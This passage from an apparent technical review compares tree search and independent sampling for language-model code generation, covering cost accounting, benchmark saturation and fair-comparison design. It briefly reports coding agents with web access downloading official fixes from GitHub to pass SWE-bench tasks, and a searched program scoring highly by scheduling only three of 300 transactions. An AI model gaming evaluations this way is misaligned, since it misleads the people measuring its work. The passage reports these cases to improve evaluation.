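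Suppose two methods solve the same share of problems. Independent sampling writes 16 programs, each from a 1,000-token prompt. Tree search writes eight, but its prompts include earlier programs and their test results, so they average 4,000 tokens. Tree search also scores each program with a separate call that reads 5,000 tokens and writes 100. Each program takes 1,000 output tokens and 20 seconds to write, and each score takes two seconds. Input costs $2 per million tokens and output $10. With prompt caching, the provider charges a tenth of the usual price for input it has already processed. This discount applies to 15 of the 16 sampling prompts and three-quarters of the tree search's input.

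| Unit | Sampling | Tree search | Cheaper method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs written | 16 | 8 | Tree search |
| Model calls | 16 | 16 | Equal |
| Tokens | 32,000 | 80,800 | Sampling |
| Cost without caching | $0.19 | $0.23 | Sampling |
| Cost with caching | $0.17 | $0.13 | Tree search |
| Time, one call at a time | 320 s | 176 s | Tree search |
| Time, samples in parallel | 20 s | 176 s | Sampling |

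The unit also determines how strong a baseline independent sampling is. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, eight attempts have a 34% chance of producing at least one correct program. With the same number of tokens as the tree search, sampling could make 40 attempts, which would raise the chance to 87%.

Sampling in parallel can save time. In *StarOR* (2026), which uses a language model to turn optimisation problems into code, going from two parallel samples to 32 doubled accuracy, from 12.45% to 24.90%. Token use rose more than sixteenfold, from 8,600 to 141,800, but the time per problem rose less than threefold, from 37 to 104 seconds.

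Token counts predict running time even less well for agents. An agent's total time is its generation time plus its tool time (*Timely Machine*, 2026), so an agent that writes few tokens can still be slow if it runs a long test suite after every edit. The number of calls has also become less informative, because providers now let users choose how much a model reasons before it answers. This setting works differently across models, and providers sometimes only partly disclose how (*What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, 2026).

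The cost of scoring nodes is easy to overlook. Wei and colleagues propose reporting generation, scoring, verification and elapsed time separately, and they estimate total computation as

computation ≈ 2 · P(gen) · T(gen) + 2 · P(score) · T(score) + verification

P is the number of parameters in each model, and T is the number of tokens it processes. If a model with 8 billion parameters processes 10,000 tokens to write programs, and a critic with 70 billion parameters reads 5,000 tokens to score them, the critic accounts for over 80% of their combined computation. Wei and colleagues conclude that using roughly 20% to 30% of computation for evaluation works well across studies.

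### Simple retries on HumanEval

Repeated attempts can greatly improve results without tree search. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) cites DeepMind's AlphaCode, which solved almost no contest problems with one attempt, over 15% with 1,000 attempts and over 30% with a million, when it could submit ten answers. According to Ding and Zhang's summary of *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown and colleagues, 2024), repeated samples from a small model often include a correct answer to more problems than a larger model solves in a single attempt.

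The other simple method is to revise a program that fails. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) found that the success of self-repair depends heavily on the quality of the feedback and on the model's ability to use it. Tree search often combines fresh attempts with revision, so it should be compared with both.

Kapoor and colleagues did this for LATS and other agents on HumanEval in April 2024, running each method five times and recording the cost. They also tested three much simpler strategies:

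- **Retry** calls the model up to five times and stops when a program passes the example tests in the problem.
- **Warming** does the same but gradually raises the temperature, which controls how random the output is, from 0 to 0.5.
- **Escalation** starts with a cheap model and switches to a more expensive one after each failure.

The table gives averages over five runs. All methods except escalation used GPT-4 throughout. LDB is an agent that debugs a program by tracing its execution.

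| Method | Problems solved (%) | Cost for all 164 problems |
|---|---|---|
| LATS (tree search) | 88.0 | $134.50 |
| Reflexion | 87.8 | $3.90 |
| LDB | 93.3 | $6.36 |
| One attempt | 89.6 | $1.93 |
| Retry | 92.0 | $2.51 |
| Warming | 93.2 | $2.45 |
| Escalation | 85.0 | $0.27 |

Warming matched LDB, the best agent, at less than half the cost. LATS cost 55 times as much as warming, and its best run (91.5%) scored below warming's worst (92.1%). Allowing up to five attempts cost only 30% more than making one, because the model usually succeeds the first time.

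With the weaker GPT-3.5, LATS raised accuracy from 73.9% for a single attempt to 80.4%. But the total cost rose from $0.05 to $9.49, enough for well over 100 single attempts at every problem. Kapoor and colleagues tested retry and warming only with GPT-4, so it is unclear how much of the improvement retries would have matched.

These results are strong evidence against using LATS on HumanEval, but they don't isolate the effect of tree search. LATS had the model write its own tests, while the retry strategies used the examples supplied with each problem. Incorrect tests could help explain why LATS did worse than a single attempt. GPT-4 also failed only about 17 HumanEval problems on its first attempt, which left little room for improvement. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that planning, reflection and debugging might be more useful on harder tasks such as SWE-bench.

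They also distinguish two reasons for measuring cost. A developer choosing an agent needs to know the price in dollars. For a scientific comparison of models, they consider computation a better measure, because prices change and some companies can charge less thanks to economies of scale.

### ReMCTS without tests

*ReMCTS* gives the simpler methods larger budgets and reports resource use in several units. Its main comparison of resource use covers 427 MBPP problems. The search receives no tests and relies instead on checks of the function's interface, the model's own reviews and weak tests that the model writes. Best-of-32 draws 32 independent programs and uses five model-written tests to choose one. Reflexion-16 revises a single program for up to 16 rounds.

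| Method | Model | Solved (%) | Total cost (yuan) | Total time (s) | Calls per problem | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-32 | Qwen3-8B | 59.95 | 3.18 | 1,502 | 44.7 | 8,290 |
| Best-of-32 | Qwen3-32B | 64.17 | 13.79 | 2,232 | 33.0 | 8,600 |
| Reflexion-16 | Qwen3-8B | 62.30 | 4.54 | 903 | 17.1 | 15,777 |
| Reflexion-16 | Qwen3-32B | 69.09 | 12.94 | 1,147 | 12.4 | 11,072 |
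| ReMCTS | Qwen3-8B | 66.74 | 3.72 | 1,980 | 19.7 | 10,295 |
| ReMCTS | Qwen3-32B | 70.49 | 13.15 | 3,053 | 19.7 | 9,735 |

ReMCTS solved the most problems with both models, but sampling used the fewest tokens, and Reflexion made the fewest calls and took the least time. Sampling cost the least in yuan with the smaller model, and Reflexion cost the least with the larger one.

The sampling baseline looks faulty, however. Drawing 32 programs and choosing one gave worse results than a single ordinary attempt, which solved 64.17% of the problems with Qwen3-8B and 71.90% with Qwen3-32B. Poor selection can't fully explain this. In a smaller run with eight samples per problem, at least one sample was correct on only 61.83% of problems with Qwen3-8B and 63.47% with Qwen3-32B, both below the single attempt's scores. Eight samples should normally solve more problems than one, so the sampling setup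 was probably at fault. One known difference is that the samples used a temperature of 0.7, while the single attempt used 0.2.

With a third model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, sampling worked as expected and slightly outperformed ReMCTS. Best-of-8 sampling solved 73.54% of MBPP problems and 95.73% of HumanEval problems, compared with 72.83% and 95.12% for ReMCTS. The differences are three problems on MBPP and one on HumanEval, so the methods were essentially tied.

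Without tests, the search scored lower than a single attempt in four of ten comparisons (five models on two benchmarks), higher in five and the same in one. Qwen3-14B dropped the most, from 66.98% to 60.42% on MBPP, or 28 fewer problems, and from 82.93% to 78.66% on HumanEval.

One of Qwen3-14B's failures shows how this can happen. The task was to find how many positions a string must be rotated before it matches the original. For "ab" the answer is 2, but the program returned −1 for any string that needs a full rotation. It failed some of the weak tests, but the model reviewed it favourably and the search accepted it.

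### ReMCTS with visible tests

Giving the search a few visible tests raised its score with every model on both benchmarks. On MBPP it had only one visible test per problem. The next table shows the percentage of problems solved by three methods that could all use the visible tests: ReMCTS, reflection along a single path for up to eight rounds, and a tree search with the same budget as ReMCTS but no memory of earlier failures.

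| Model | Benchmark | Tree search without memory | Single-path reflection | ReMCTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | HumanEval | 86.59 | 86.59 | 93.90 |
| Qwen3-8B | MBPP | 66.74 | 81.97 | 74.24 |
| Qwen3-32B | HumanEval | 93.90 | 93.29 | 95.12 |
| Qwen3-32B | MBPP | 71.19 | 86.89 | 77.99 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | HumanEval | 96.34 | 96.34 | 98.78 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | MBPP | 75.88 | 94.15 | 81.03 |

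ReMCTS did best on HumanEval, by 12 problems with Qwen3-8B, two with Qwen3-32B and four with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Reflection did best on MBPP, by 33 to 56 problems, and needed only about two or three rounds on average. The sampling baselines didn't use the visible tests, so these experiments don't show whether ReMCTS would beat independent samples checked against those tests.

### How much of ReMCTS is tree search?

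ReMCTS's trees were, on average, less than two levels deep. At depth 1, every program is a new answer to the original problem, much like an independent sample. On most problems, the search made few revisions of revisions, where choosing the right branch would matter most.

The trees were also narrower than intended. The search could add up to five programs per iteration, but it discarded duplicates and programs it couldn't parse. With Qwen3-8B on MBPP without tests, it averaged 3.2 iterations, enough for about 16 programs, but kept only 2.4. The low temperature probably made many of the programs identical. This may also help explain why reflection won on MBPP, because each round of reflection changes the prompt, making the model more likely to write something different.

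*ReMCTS* also evaluates a plain tree search without the memory or the model's reviews, which had no consistent advantage over independent sampling. Without access to tests, this search solved three more MBPP problems than a single attempt with Qwen3-8B, but nine fewer with Qwen3-32B and seven fewer with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On HumanEval, where the sampling baseline looks more reasonable, it solved three more problems than best-of-8 with Qwen3-8B and one more with Qwen3-32B, but six fewer with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

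When both had visible tests, the full system scored an average of 5.07 points higher than the memory-free tree search over the six combinations, while using only about 4% more tokens in total. This is good evidence for the additions as a group, but better prompts could explain the improvement just as well as better selection.

### Other matched comparisons

AB-MCTS slightly outperformed repeated sampling with the same number of calls. *Optimizing Prompt Sequences using Monte Carlo Tree Search for LLM-Based Optimization* (2025) reports a similar result for programs that solve optimisation problems. Three search simulations solved 82 of 100 problems, while three direct generations solved 78. But a search simulation can involve several prompts, and the full search used an average of 64,584 tokens, so three direct generations are a weak baseline for a comparison at equal compute.

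*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) matches budgets more carefully. Code evolution keeps a pool of programs and repeatedly has a model improve some of them. Like tree search, it uses earlier results to guide later attempts, though it needn't use UCT. The paper compares existing code evolution systems with independent sampling and with sequential sampling, which shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully. Neither baseline favours programs with higher scores.

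With a budget of $20 per problem, independent sampling equalled or beat ShinkaEvolve, a code-evolution system, on four of nine mathematical problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. Both baselines finished in one to three hours, while ShinkaEvolve took about ten. When each method could write 50 programs per task, both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten optimisation tasks. In ten machine-learning competitions with a 24-hour limit, sequential sampling beat AIDE, a specialised system, in six, and independent sampling beat it in two. Showing the model earlier work therefore sometimes helped, even without a rule for choosing the best of it.

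Guided search has also beaten independent sampling at equal numbers of samples. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), GPT-5 proposed ideas for nanoGPT, a task about training a small language model. Evolutionary search and independent sampling performed about equally at first. The search moved ahead once it could use the results of its first 80 samples, and it stayed ahead up to 240. Its later prompts also contained earlier results, so the two methods may not have used the same number of tokens.

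### Repository tasks

Equal-cost comparisons are rarer for repository agents. In their work on SWE-Exp, Chen and colleagues found that SWE-Search with DeepSeek-V3 averaged 189,100 tokens, $0.12 and 12 minutes 37 seconds per issue. They compared these figures with those for SWE-Exp, but not with independent runs on the same budget. *From Historical Patches to Repair Plans* (2026) reports the calls and tokens used by its MCTS baseline but leaves a matched-budget comparison for future work.

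The closest test is SWE-Replay, which branches from saved attempts but has no value function or backup. With the same number of attempts, it resolved slightly more issues than independent sampling and cost less. Ding and Zhang calculated costs assuming that all earlier text was stored in a prompt cache, which could favour branching. But with Gemini 2.5 Pro, branching also used 14.0% fewer input tokens and 12.5% fewer output tokens, so the saving didn't depend on the cache.

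The saving depended on which attempts the system reused. On a 50-issue subset with Devstral Small 2, fresh attempts resolved 52% of issues at $1.73 per issue. Branching from random steps resolved 56% at $1.78. When the system first discarded attempts that broke existing tests, branching still resolved 56%, and the cost fell to $1.53. The four-point gain is only two issues, so the experiment is stronger evidence about cost than about accuracy.

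Ding and Zhang also offer a simplified mathematical argument for branching. They assume that each fresh attempt succeeds with a small probability *p*, that branching from a correct attempt always succeeds, and that branching from a wrong one almost never does. Under these assumptions, SWE-Replay is at least as likely as a fresh attempt to succeed at attempt *t* if, once a correct attempt exists, it chooses a step from that attempt with probability at least about 1/(*t* − 1), which is roughly the chance of picking it at random from the *t* − 1 earlier attempts.

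Under these assumptions, however, branching mostly repeats successes the system has already found. If *p* is 5%, ten fresh attempts have a 40% chance of producing at least one correct patch. SWE-Replay would have only a 24% chance, because about half of its attempts after the first would branch from wrong ones. Extra copies of a correct patch can still help, since the system chooses its final patch by majority vote, but they don't solve any issue for which the system had no correct patch.

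Branching may still reach new solutions in practice, because an agent can recover from a wrong attempt. Ding and Zhang found that SWE-Replay visited rarely explored files more often than independent sampling did. In one case, the issue mentioned `message.py`, and the fresh attempts concentrated on that file. A branched attempt found the fault in `utils.py` and fixed it.

### What a fair test must hold fixed

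A fair comparison needs more than an equal number of attempts:

- **The model and its settings.** Both methods should use the same model version and reasoning effort. Each should also get the same opportunity to tune settings such as temperature at the budget being tested. *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs* (2026) did this for its MCTS baseline on mathematics problems, trying several exploration constants and numbers of children with 15,000 tokens per problem.
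- **The information available.** Prompts, tests and hints about a fault's location should match. Gideoni and colleagues found that ShinkaEvolve reached its best published result on a circle-packing problem in all three runs with an expert prompt, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt. Feedback can also differ by accident. In the comparison by Princis and colleagues with CodeLlama-13B, tuning under a time limit selected a version of MCTS that ran no tests, while the sampling method it lost to did run them.
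- **The full cost.** The budget should include scoring, reflections, test-writing and failed calls. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) recommends declaring one unit and reporting separately any resource that can't be converted to it. Results at several budgets are more useful than one, because the better method can change as the budget grows.
- **Stopping and selection.** If the search can stop when a program passes the tests, sampling should be able to do the same. Both methods should choose their final answer in the same way. Researchers should also report how often at least one candidate was correct, which separates finding a solution from recognising it.
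- **The problems and the number of runs.** Both methods should attempt the same problems, and enough of them to detect a small difference. On 500 issues, a resolve rate near 60% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, as large as SWE-Replay's gain with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Comparing the methods issue by issue reduces this uncertainty, and repeated runs show how much the results vary by chance.

To measure the effect of the tree itself, researchers also need a baseline that gets the same feedback and can revise earlier programs, but chooses which ones to revise at random. If this baseline does as well as tree search at the same cost, any gain over independent sampling comes from revision and feedback rather than from the selection rule.

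## Do the gains survive stronger models and harder benchmarks?

Even a fair comparison holds only for the models and problems it used. Most tests of tree search for code used models from 2023 to 2025, and newer models appear to gain less from it. SWE-Replay, for example, had a smaller lead over independent sampling with Gemini 3 Pro than with its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gains can shrink for several reasons, and in some cases search could still improve results a lot.

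### Four reasons for a smaller gain

The gain from search may look small because the benchmark is nearly solved. In 2024, SWE-Search removed about 7% of GPT-4o's failures on SWE-bench Lite. If a single attempt already resolved 95% of issues, the same 7% reduction in failures would raise the score by only about a third of a percentage point.

A model trained to reason at length may already search for a solution before it answers. It can try an approach, detect a mistake and start again, so an outer tree search may only repeat that work.

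The model's samples may also be too alike. A pass@1 of 60% could mean that the model has a 60% chance of solving each problem, or that it always solves the same 60% of problems. Five attempts would solve about 99% of the problems in the first case but only 60% in the second. Tree search has the same problem, because the same model writes all its branches.

Or the score may be unable to detect the remaining mistakes, in which case a search can generate a correct program but still submit a wrong one.

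| Explanation | What measurements would show | What would bring the gain back |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark nearly solved | One attempt solves almost everything | Harder problems |
| Model backtracks by itself | The gain falls as the model reasons for longer, even with many failures left | Less reasoning per attempt |
| Samples too alike | pass@k hardly rises as *k* grows | Varied prompts, a higher temperature or a second model |
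| Score misses the errors | pass@k rises, but the submitted answers don't improve | Better tests or a better critic |

To tell these apart, researchers would need to run the same search with one model at several levels of reasoning effort, on an easy benchmark and a hard one. For each run, they would report how often a single attempt succeeds, how often at least one candidate is correct, and how often the submitted candidate is correct. Nobody appears to have published that experiment.

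### The closest tests

SWE-Replay comes closest, although it branches from saved attempts without using MCTS. The last column shows the percentage by which it reduced failures compared with independent sampling.

| Model | Benchmark | Independent sampling (%) | SWE-Replay (%) | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | SWE-bench Verified | 58.0 | 60.2 | 5.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | SWE-bench Verified | 75.4 | 75.6 | 0.8% |
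| Devstral Small 2 | Multilingual version | 31.0 | 38.0 | 10.1% |

If a shortage of unsolved issues were the only cause, the method should have removed about the same share of failures with both Gemini models. Gemini 3 Pro would then have resolved six more issues, but it resolved only one more. That shortfall of five issues out of 500 could easily be chance. Harder problems didn't reliably restore the gain either. They should leave more failures to fix, but Devstral gained only a quarter of a point on SWE-bench Pro.

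The multilingual benchmark contains different issues as well as different programming languages, so its larger gain can't be attributed to language. Isolating the effect of language would require equivalent issues in several languages, and no repository-level tree search has been tested that way.

Stronger models don't always gain less from search. APRMCTS gained least with its smallest models, and CodeTree did worse than independent sampling with a small model, probably because weak models judge programs poorly. Search might therefore help mid-strength models most, since they can recognise a good program but don't usually write one on the first attempt. This is a guess from a few systems, and ReMCTS's results without tests showed no steady trend across three sizes of Qwen3.

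### The standing of SWE-bench

SWE-bench Lite is close to solved for the strongest models. HarnessTax, a 2026 study by Pan, Yang and colleagues at UC Berkeley and Arena, paired seven models with three harnesses. A harness is the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and controls how much of the history it sees. According to PyTorchKR's *HarnessTax* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, every pairing made three attempts at the same 30 randomly chosen issues from SWE-bench Lite, with at most 100 turns per attempt and no outside network access.

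In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026), the best pairing solved 97.8% of its attempts, or 88 of 90. The study averaged three attempts per issue, so this figure describes single runs, without tree search or selection among patches. The 30 issues are only a tenth of SWE-bench Lite and may be easier than the rest, but on this sample even a perfect search could have added only 2.2 points.

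*Same model, 5x the bill, depending on the harness* (Fuentes Leone, 2026) reports that the harness made little difference to success, but cost varied up to fivefold for the same quality. Claude Fable 5 had a pass rate of about 97% in all three harnesses, while Claude Code cost twice as much as Pi, a much simpler harness.

SWE-bench Verified leaves a little more room for improvement. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) separated the 45 issues that annotators expected to take an engineer at least an hour from 447 easier ones. Claude Opus 5.5, running in Claude Code with one attempt at each issue per run, resolved 422 of the easier issues and 36 or 37 of the harder ones, or about 93% overall. If search cut the remaining failures by 7%, as SWE-Search did with GPT-4o, it would resolve two or three more issues.

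Identical runs can differ by more than that. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka describe an experiment by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, who ran each of several agents ten times on SWE-bench Verified. An agent's pass@1 varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. They estimated that detecting a gain of two points takes about nine runs, and a gain of one point about 36. Most papers on tree search report one run, so a small gain on this benchmark is now weak evidence of improvement.

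Liu and Han's reruns also show that repeated attempts vary, so extra ones still have some value on hard issues. On the 45 hardest issues, two runs of the same model in the same harness gave different outcomes on a median of 13% of issues. If neither run is better overall, only the second run resolves about half of those. A second attempt, with a perfect way to choose between the two patches, would therefore add about 6.5 percentage points.

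High scores on SWE-bench Verified are also hard to interpret. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024 and stopped using it in February 2026. Its *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) cites flawed tests and contamination (benchmark material in models' training data), and recommends SWE-bench Pro instead. Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026) argues that every leaderboard should publish its audits and leakage checks, along with a second score on any cleaner subset.

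Leaks can also happen during a run. When Liu and Han first gave their agents web access, 71% of the attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official fix from GitHub. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off network access. An agent that remembers or downloads the fix will succeed with or without tree search, so the comparison will show no gain from tree search even if it would help on new code.

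### Harder benchmarks

Newer benchmarks leave far more room for improvement. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) uses 80 private tasks chosen to avoid contamination, 61 from repositories and 19 from recent programming contests. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) has ten tasks, such as changes to billing or taxes, from companies' private code. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) grades both whether a change works and whether it is good enough for a project's maintainers to accept.

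| Benchmark | Model | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite, 30 issues | Best of 21 pairings | 97.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 391 easier issues | Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.1–95.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 45 hardest issues | Claude Opus 5.5 | 80–84 |
| Arjmandi's private tasks | GPT-5.5 | 54.4–55.6 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5 |
| Real-SWE | Claude Fable 5.1 | 38.8 |

The ranges cover different harnesses, and the scores don't all measure the same thing. FrontierCode's score is a weighted total of graded requirements, and a solution that misses an essential requirement gets zero. Real-SWE has only ten tasks, although its results cover 640 attempts across eight combinations of model and harness. GPT-5.5 is older than the Claude models in the table.

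A benchmark can understate the differences between systems well before any of them reaches 100%. On FrontierCode 1.1, six leading models scored between 47.0% and 54.6%, a spread of 7.6 points. On version 2.0, where the reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average, the same six scored between 23.9% and 45.5%, a spread of 21.6 points. The difference between two search methods could shrink in the same way on an easier benchmark.

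The top SWE-bench scores in the table came from one long run per attempt. HarnessTax, Arjmandi, and Liu and Han compared harnesses but didn't test tree search or choosing the best of several parallel attempts, so their results don't show what either would add to the strongest models. Real-SWE likewise ranks combinations of a model and a harness.

In SPROUT, returning to earlier steps with feedback from the grading tests roughly doubled GPT 5.6 Luna's resolve rate on DeepSWE, a harder benchmark. The model was therefore capable of solving many of the tasks it had failed, but its own backtracking during a single attempt hadn't found the fixes. The result doesn't show whether a search could find and recognise those fixes with ordinary tests.

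Arjmandi found that agents can also fail to recognize a correct patch within a single run. Of 81 runs that he cancelled at the time limit, 22 had already produced a patch that passed. A better way to detect that the task was finished would have helped these agents more than exploring another branch.

### Planning within one long run

If strong models organise their own work, outside structure should help them less than it helps weak ones. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple kind of structure, a written plan. The harness prompts the model for a plan before it acts, lets it update the plan and shows it the current version at every turn. This is much less structure than tree search provides, since there is only one plan and no branches.

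The table shows resolve rates on SWE-bench Verified, in percent, and the average cost per issue. Nemotron-3 is a family of open-weight models in three sizes.

| Model | Without a plan | With a plan | Cost without | Cost with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 13.6 | 25.2 | $0.02 | $0.09 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 46.6 | 44.0 | $0.25 | $0.34 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 67.8 | 65.8 | $3.31 | $2.33 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5-128B | 69.0 | 68.6 | $4.65 | $3.14 |

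Planning nearly doubled the smallest model's score, which was the only statistically significant change in accuracy. It cut the cost by about 30% for the two strongest models, mainly because they did less checking after editing the code.

With a plan, the share of the smallest model's runs that ended before it had edited any file fell from 68.6% to 27.8%. The plan kept the model working, and the model didn't have to explore alternatives to benefit. These results fit the idea that strong models need less outside structure, but they don't show that such models have no use for a search tree.

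A model's strength also doesn't always predict how added structure will affect it. When Fan and colleagues took away the special tools for reading and editing files and left only a command line, the 550-billion-parameter Nemotron improved from 65.8% to 69.4% at less than half the cost. Mistral, which had scored slightly higher than Nemotron with the full set of tools, fell from 68.6% to 45.4%. A search that suits one strong model could likewise fail with another.

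Context limits can also distort comparisons between a tree search and a single run. An agent can backtrack only while its history fits in the model's context window, the amount of text it can read at once. In the same experiments, with a 32,000-token window and no method for shortening the history, an average of 78.7% of SWE-bench runs overflowed. Shortening the history raised the resolve rate by an average of 35.7 points with that window, but by only 2.7 points with a 128,000-token window. A tree search whose branches restart from early steps also keeps histories short, so it could easily beat an agent that keeps running out of space, without any benefit from exploration.

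For weaker models, one good plan might replace a search over many mediocre ones. In *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) had one model write a plan and another write the program, and turned off extended reasoning where the model allowed it. On 175 LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 66.9% when it did both jobs, while the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B solved 71.1% using GPT-5.6 Sol's plans. Qwen3-4B solved 37.7% with plans from a 27-billion-parameter model, compared with 27.4% for Qwen3-32B writing programs directly.

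RethinkMCTS, by contrast, searches among plans written by the same model that writes the code. A single plan from a stronger model would be a useful baseline, particularly if it costs less than 16 rollouts. Wang and colleagues didn't run a tree search, so their results don't show whether such a plan would outperform the search.

### DeepSeek's failed attempt

The best-known negative result comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) describes an attempt to improve a reasoning model with MCTS the way DeepMind's AlphaZero improved at board games, by learning from its own searches.

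The model was prompted to divide its answers into steps, and a value model guided the search over those steps. The questions and the answers found by the search became training data for both models. The improved models would then run a better search and produce better data for the next round.

The researchers met two obstacles. First, the number of possible continuations grows far faster in text generation than in chess. They limited how far the search could extend each node, but this made it more likely to settle on a mediocre approach. Second, they found it hard to train a value model that could accurately score unfinished reasoning. The value model guides every step of the search, so its mistakes affect everything that follows. They also couldn't reproduce the steady improvement in the value model that drives progress in board games.

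This was a failure to make a model improve itself through repeated rounds of search. The researchers still thought that MCTS could improve answers at inference time, provided it has a good value model from the start. Their difficulty with the value model may be smaller for code, where tests can score a finished program, but it remains for partial programs and the early steps of a repository task, which tests can't score directly.

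DeepSeek succeeded with a simpler method. Its researchers had the model write complete answers and rewarded the correct ones, using tests to check code. During training, the model began to write longer reasoning, recheck earlier steps and switch to a different approach when one failed. This internal backtracking might make an outer search redundant. Unlike MCTS, it uses no visit counts or values, and the model works through the alternatives one after another, with the abandoned ones still in its context.

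### Search as a source of training data

Other researchers have had more success with a single round of search, or with search as one part of training. *SRA-MCTS* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, IJCAI 2025) uses search to teach small models to plan. The model searches over reasoning steps in plain language, scores them itself, and turns the best sequence into code. The researchers then train the same model on the results, without answers or scores from a stronger model.

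The trained models improved at several sizes. The method also worked in cases where training on ordinary step-by-step reasoning made a model worse. Gains in pass@10 were notable, which suggests that the training didn't just make the models repeat the same solution. This matters for any later search, because narrow training can produce samples too similar to give the search useful alternatives.

*Empowering RepoQA-Agent based on Reinforcement Learning Driven by Monte-carlo Tree Search* (2025) applies the idea to an agent that answers questions about a repository. During training, MCTS produces varied sequences of tool calls, and the agent learns from their rewards. Its answers were 16.0% more complete than those of a method that retrieved no code, and 19.5% more complete than those of one that retrieved code repeatedly. Training was 33% more efficient than with ordinary reinforcement learning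 for agents. The efficiency figure is the most relevant to MCTS, since the completeness gains also reflect the benefit of training the agent at all.

Both projects run the search once, during training, so each later request needs only an ordinary run of the model. This makes a large search easier to justify than it would be on every request, but independent sampling is a strong alternative here too. Researchers can sample many solutions separately, keep the ones that pass the tests and train on those. To show that the tree adds something, they would have to generate both datasets with the same amount of computation and train the same model on each.

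## Does search do better when programs are scored by measured performance?

Most of the searches described so far stop once a program passes every test. When the score is a measurement, such as running time or the accuracy of a model's predictions, a search can keep improving the program. For example, if a revision cuts running time from 2,000 microseconds to 1,900, the search can detect the difference and build on it, whereas pass-or-fail tests would give both versions a score of 1.

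Small improvements can add up. Suppose each revision has a 20% chance of cutting the running time by a tenth and otherwise achieves nothing. If the search always revises its fastest program, 50 revisions will produce about ten such cuts, reducing the running time by about 65% in total. A program written from scratch would need all ten improvements at once. If each had the same 20% chance of appearing, that would happen about once in ten million attempts. Real programs eventually run out of easy improvements, so this is close to the best case for search.

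Measurements can also mislead. Suppose a search trains 100 models that are all 80% accurate and tests each on a different set of 1,000 examples. The highest-scoring model will appear to be about 83% accurate by luck alone, and the search will concentrate on the program that produced it, even though that program is no better than the others.

Some programs get a high score without doing the task. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) describe a search for a program to schedule 300 transactions. The winning program scored five times the baseline by scheduling only three. When the researchers excluded such programs, that search's lead over independent sampling fell to 2%.

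### Search policy and operators on MLE-bench

Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, tested how much the search method matters when an agent builds machine-learning models. They used MLE-bench Lite, a set of 22 past competitions from Kaggle, a website that hosts predictive-modeling contests. The agent writes a program that trains a model, and its score is how often the result would have won a medal against the human competitors. Each run lasted 24 hours on one GPU.

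An agent can be split into a search policy, which picks the program to work on next, and operators, which are mostly prompts that tell the language model what to do with that program. AIDE, the best earlier agent on this benchmark, has operators for drafting a program, fixing a crash and improving a program that works. Its policy is greedy, so apart from repairs it always works on the program with the best validation score.

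Toledo and colleagues replaced this policy with MCTS. Each node holds a complete program, and each expansion adds five revisions. The search scores each program by cross-validation, in which the program trains on four-fifths of the data and predicts the remaining fifth, repeating this for each fifth. It rescales the scores to between 0 and 1 so that the exploration bonus has a consistent effect across tasks. It also explores much less than standard UCT, because its exploration constant C is 0.25 rather than 1.41. For a child with one visit whose parent has 20, this lowers the bonus from 2.44 to 0.43.

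With AIDE's operators, the search policy made almost no difference. MCTS won about the same number of medals whether the exploration constant C was 0, 0.25 or 0.75, and an evolutionary search did no better.

Toledo and colleagues then wrote new operators. These prompt the model for simple ideas at first and more complex ones as a node gains children. When the model improves a program, its prompt includes only the earlier revisions of that program, which encourages variety. The prompt for fixing a bug includes every previous attempt to fix it. The new prompts also encourage longer reasoning, which roughly doubled the number of tokens the model wrote.

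The table compares how three changes affect the medal rate. The first is a move to AIRA-dojo, the team's own environment for running agents.

| Change | Model | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment, with AIDE throughout | o1-preview | 35.2 | 45.9 |
| Operators, with greedy search throughout | DeepSeek-R1 | 39.8 | 45.5 |
| Greedy search to MCTS, with the new operators throughout | DeepSeek-R1 | 45.5 | about 47 |

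The search policy mattered least. Toledo and colleagues ran each task 20 times with DeepSeek-R1, so the gain from MCTS over greedy search was between seven and ten medals in 440 runs. With OpenAI's o3, the two policies won about the same number of medals. Greedy search won slightly more gold medals with R1, and MCTS won slightly more with o3.

Such small differences need many runs to confirm. Toledo and colleagues show that the ranking of agents can change when each task has only a few runs, and recommend at least 10 runs, preferably 20. *AIRA₂* (2026) also reports each agent's percentile among the human competitors, because a tiny change in score near a medal boundary can change the medal count.

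Newer models have made a larger difference than MCTS did. *MARS* (2026) lists AIRA-dojo with a medal rate of 40.9% using Gemini 2.5 Pro and 56.1% using Gemini 3 Pro on the same 22 tasks. *Pro² Agent* (2026) reports medals on 76.0% of the full set of 75 tasks, with 48 hours per task.

### Overfitting to the validation score

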